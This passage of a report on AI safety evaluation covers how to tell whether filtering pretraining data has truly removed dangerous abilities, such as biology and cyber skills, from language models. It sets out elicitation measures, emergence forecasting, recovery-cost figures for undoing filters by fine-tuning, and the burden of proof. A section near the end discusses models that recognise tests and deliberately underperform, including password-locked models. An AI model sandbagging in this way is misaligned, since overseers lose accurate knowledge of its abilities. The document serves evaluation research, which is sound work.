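With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Suppose two hypothetical models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits, and end with a loss of 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. If one model's loss falls to 0.2 after five examples, its EDL is about 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. If the other's falls steadily over all 1,000, its EDL is about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already.

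Experiments on harmless tasks support this distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and that a single example can be enough. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters training can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny share of a model with billions.

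Developers could use EDL to check a filter by fine-tuning the filtered model and its unfiltered twin on the same proxy task. If the filtered model needs only slightly more bits to reach the same score, the filter probably left most of the ability in place.

A low EDL can mislead, though. Donoway and colleagues show that EDL is near zero when a model trains on random labels, because there is nothing general to learn. A low EDL therefore indicates a hidden ability only if performance has improved. Learning the answer format can also produce an early drop in loss unrelated to the ability. Because EDL averages over the whole task, a crucial fact that matters in one question out of 1,000 adds very little to it.

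### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also help predict when an ability will appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models fine-tuned on a task rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold further towards weaker models. The researchers describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, then rising in a straight line:

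performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the starting level and A is the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit a curve with parameters k, α and C, and extend it to the few examples that would fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

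They tested the law by fitting it to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and comparing its predictions with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted a prediction as successful if its loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. By that standard, they could predict the threshold on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

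A prediction that reaches 4.3-fold ahead in compute gives little warning. If budgets grow fourfold and compute requirements fall sixfold each year, as in earlier examples, the warning is about five and a half months, and a 1.9-fold reach gives less than three. The standard for success is also loose. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the compute, so a successful prediction could miss by almost as much as its reach, though many of the actual errors were much smaller. For abilities that small models already show, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI made accurate forecasts across a thousandfold range of compute.

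They also applied the law to a set of difficult programming problems that Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters almost never solved. It predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test. They expect fine-tuning to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an autonomous agent. Many cyber attacks also combine many skills.

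Another of their experiments is closer to testing a filter. Two OpenLLaMA series differed only in their pretraining data, and the law correctly predicted which would pass the MMLU threshold first. Losses on different training data aren't comparable, so the researchers measured both series' loss on a separate text collection. A developer could compare filtered and unfiltered data the same way, using models too small to show the ability without fine-tuning.

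But the law may not hold for filtered models. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability already there. In a filtered model, fine-tuning could also supply the missing knowledge, which might move the threshold differently.

### Measuring very low success rates

Sampling many answers can reveal an ability before it shows up in ordinary tests. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep answering until it has given r correct answers, usually one or two, and estimate its success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, they can measure rates of about one in 100,000. They then fit a curve to the success rates of models with different numbers of parameters, N:

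success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

They used models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 per cent, and the true rate was 5.990. This was the best of four predictions, and the others were off by about 2, 3 and 19 per cent of the true rate. The extrapolation was also short, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the 1.5-billion one.

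Some abilities improved faster than the formula allows. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, the growth rate increased as models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that combining several steps that each follow the formula can't cause this acceleration. They suggest that a model may have several internal ways to solve a task, and that one that is weak in small models becomes the main one in larger models. This explanation fits their curves, but they have not looked for the mechanisms.

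A slow improvement in small filtered models might not continue at the same pace in large ones. The method also needs an automatic way to check answers, and it doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small differences.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looks inside the model for a mechanism that forms before the ability. Howe used this mechanism to forecast when individual training runs of small models would acquire an ability. The mechanism alone did not reliably show that the ability would follow. In one artificial language, where the mechanism was useful for another reason, it formed in all ten runs that had been prevented from acquiring the ability. A stricter rule that combined it with other evidence gave no false alarms. If researchers knew which mechanism a dangerous ability required, the absence of that mechanism would be better evidence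 than a low score that the ability had been kept out, but Howe limits the method to abilities with known precursors.

All these forecasts depend on careful experiments with small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that models of 4 to 34 million parameters are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to find an accurate one. Comparing twin models that are poorly tuned could therefore show a false difference or hide a real one. The paper also limits its advice to experiments that change the model and keep the data fixed, whereas a test of filtering changes the data and keeps the model fixed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) addresses noise in the benchmarks, and proposes checking a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio before using it to make predictions from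 small models.

### What recovery costs can and cannot show

Recovery cost is the most direct measure of whether an ability is missing or only hidden, but studies measure it in different ways:

| Study | Model and protection | Further training (million tokens) | Compute cost (dollars) | What had to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, document filter | 305 | About 50 | Score on biology questions |
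| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, protein filter | 790–1,310 | 47–79 | Loss on viral proteins |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, SGTM | 92 | About 0.50 | Loss on biology articles |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion, DETER | 2.1 | Under 0.10 | Loss on medical articles |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million, GRAM | Tested up to 0.5 | Under 0.01 | Loss on restricted subjects |

The 50-dollar figure for O'Brien and colleagues' model is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of the cost of one training run. The last three dollar figures are rough calculations based on the price and efficiency from the protein experiment.

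In the top two rows, which model ranks as more durable depends on the unit. O'Brien and colleagues' language model trained for up to 10,000 steps and the protein model for about 3,000 to 5,000, so the language model looks two to three times as durable. But each step in the protein experiment used about nine times as many tokens, so the protein model is about three to four times as durable when measured in tokens. Its lead is larger still as a share of pretraining tokens, at 0.25 to 0.42 per cent against 0.06 per cent, because it had less pretraining. The two are nearly equal in dollars, because the language model has more than twice as many parameters and needs more compute per token.

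Someone who wants to restore an ability cares mainly about the total cost, including data and skilled labour. Compute may be a small part of that, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost about 4,000 times the estimated cost of the training run. The number of tokens needed to restore the ability is more useful for comparing methods on the same model and data, and the number of bits would be better still for judging whether the model already had the ability.

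The result depends as much on what researchers measure as on the unit they use. At 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues' filtered model needed 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to recover its loss on the slowest group of viral proteins, but only 4.8 to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ to recover its average performance at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Predicting mutation effects, the more practical ability, took about a third as much compute to recover.

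Measuring loss or mutation prediction does not directly test a hazardous skill. A model can predict the words of a laboratory manual well and still be unable to help when an experiment goes wrong. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the scores of such protein models to biological risk. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers gave the recovered model, the filtered model and the twin the same realistic task, with the tools a user would have.

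### Unforeseen abilities and deliberate failure

Every method described here requires someone to name the ability first. A filter needs a description of what to remove, Snell and colleagues' method needs examples of the task, Hu and colleagues' method needs a way to check answers, and Howe's method needs a known mechanism. A developer can therefore have excellent evidence about a model's abilities in pathogen biology and none about a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues note that no practical theory yet predicts which abilities a given body of training data will produce. They also ask whether filtering one subject could unintentionally affect abilities in another.

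Broad tests reduce this problem but don't solve it. A sharp rise in general programming skill, for example, would be a reason to look for new kinds of cyber attack even if the model had failed all the existing tests, but the testers would still not know which kinds to look for.

A model could also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Twins, seeds and large samples don't guard against this, because a model that always holds back in tests would fail even millions of attempts. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations is a better check because it trains the model directly to succeed. Reinforcement learning may work less well because it can reward only successes the model produces.

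The experiments with password-locked models are encouraging on this point, but researchers had trained those models to hide their abilities unless given a password. According to the paper, natural failures of elicitation may differ. A model that understood why it was being fine-tuned and worked against that purpose would be a harder case.

### The burden of proof

Because these limits leave room for doubt, the result of a safety assessment often depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the cases that Bengio and colleagues describe, companies assumed that their models might be able to give meaningful help with biological weapons until they had evidence against it. They added safeguards because tests could not rule this out, without waiting for tests to show that the models could give such help.

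If developers must keep a safeguard until tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a weak test leads to more caution. If 300 failed attempts are compatible with a 1 per cent success rate, and that rate would be dangerous, the developer has to test further or keep the safeguard. If developers instead added safeguards only after a model had demonstrated the ability, a weak test would make release easier, and they would have less reason to improve the test.

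A developer who wants to rely on filtering in place of other safeguards therefore has to show that the ability is absent, not just that nobody has found it. Some doubt may be acceptable for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can monitor its use and add restrictions later. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs at a lower level of capability, since they lose those controls at release.

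A developer can't prove that an ability is permanently absent from an open-weight model because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The developer can show that the best attacks tried so far require at least a certain amount of resources, and that this is more than the people it is worried about could put in, or more than they would need to get the same help elsewhere.
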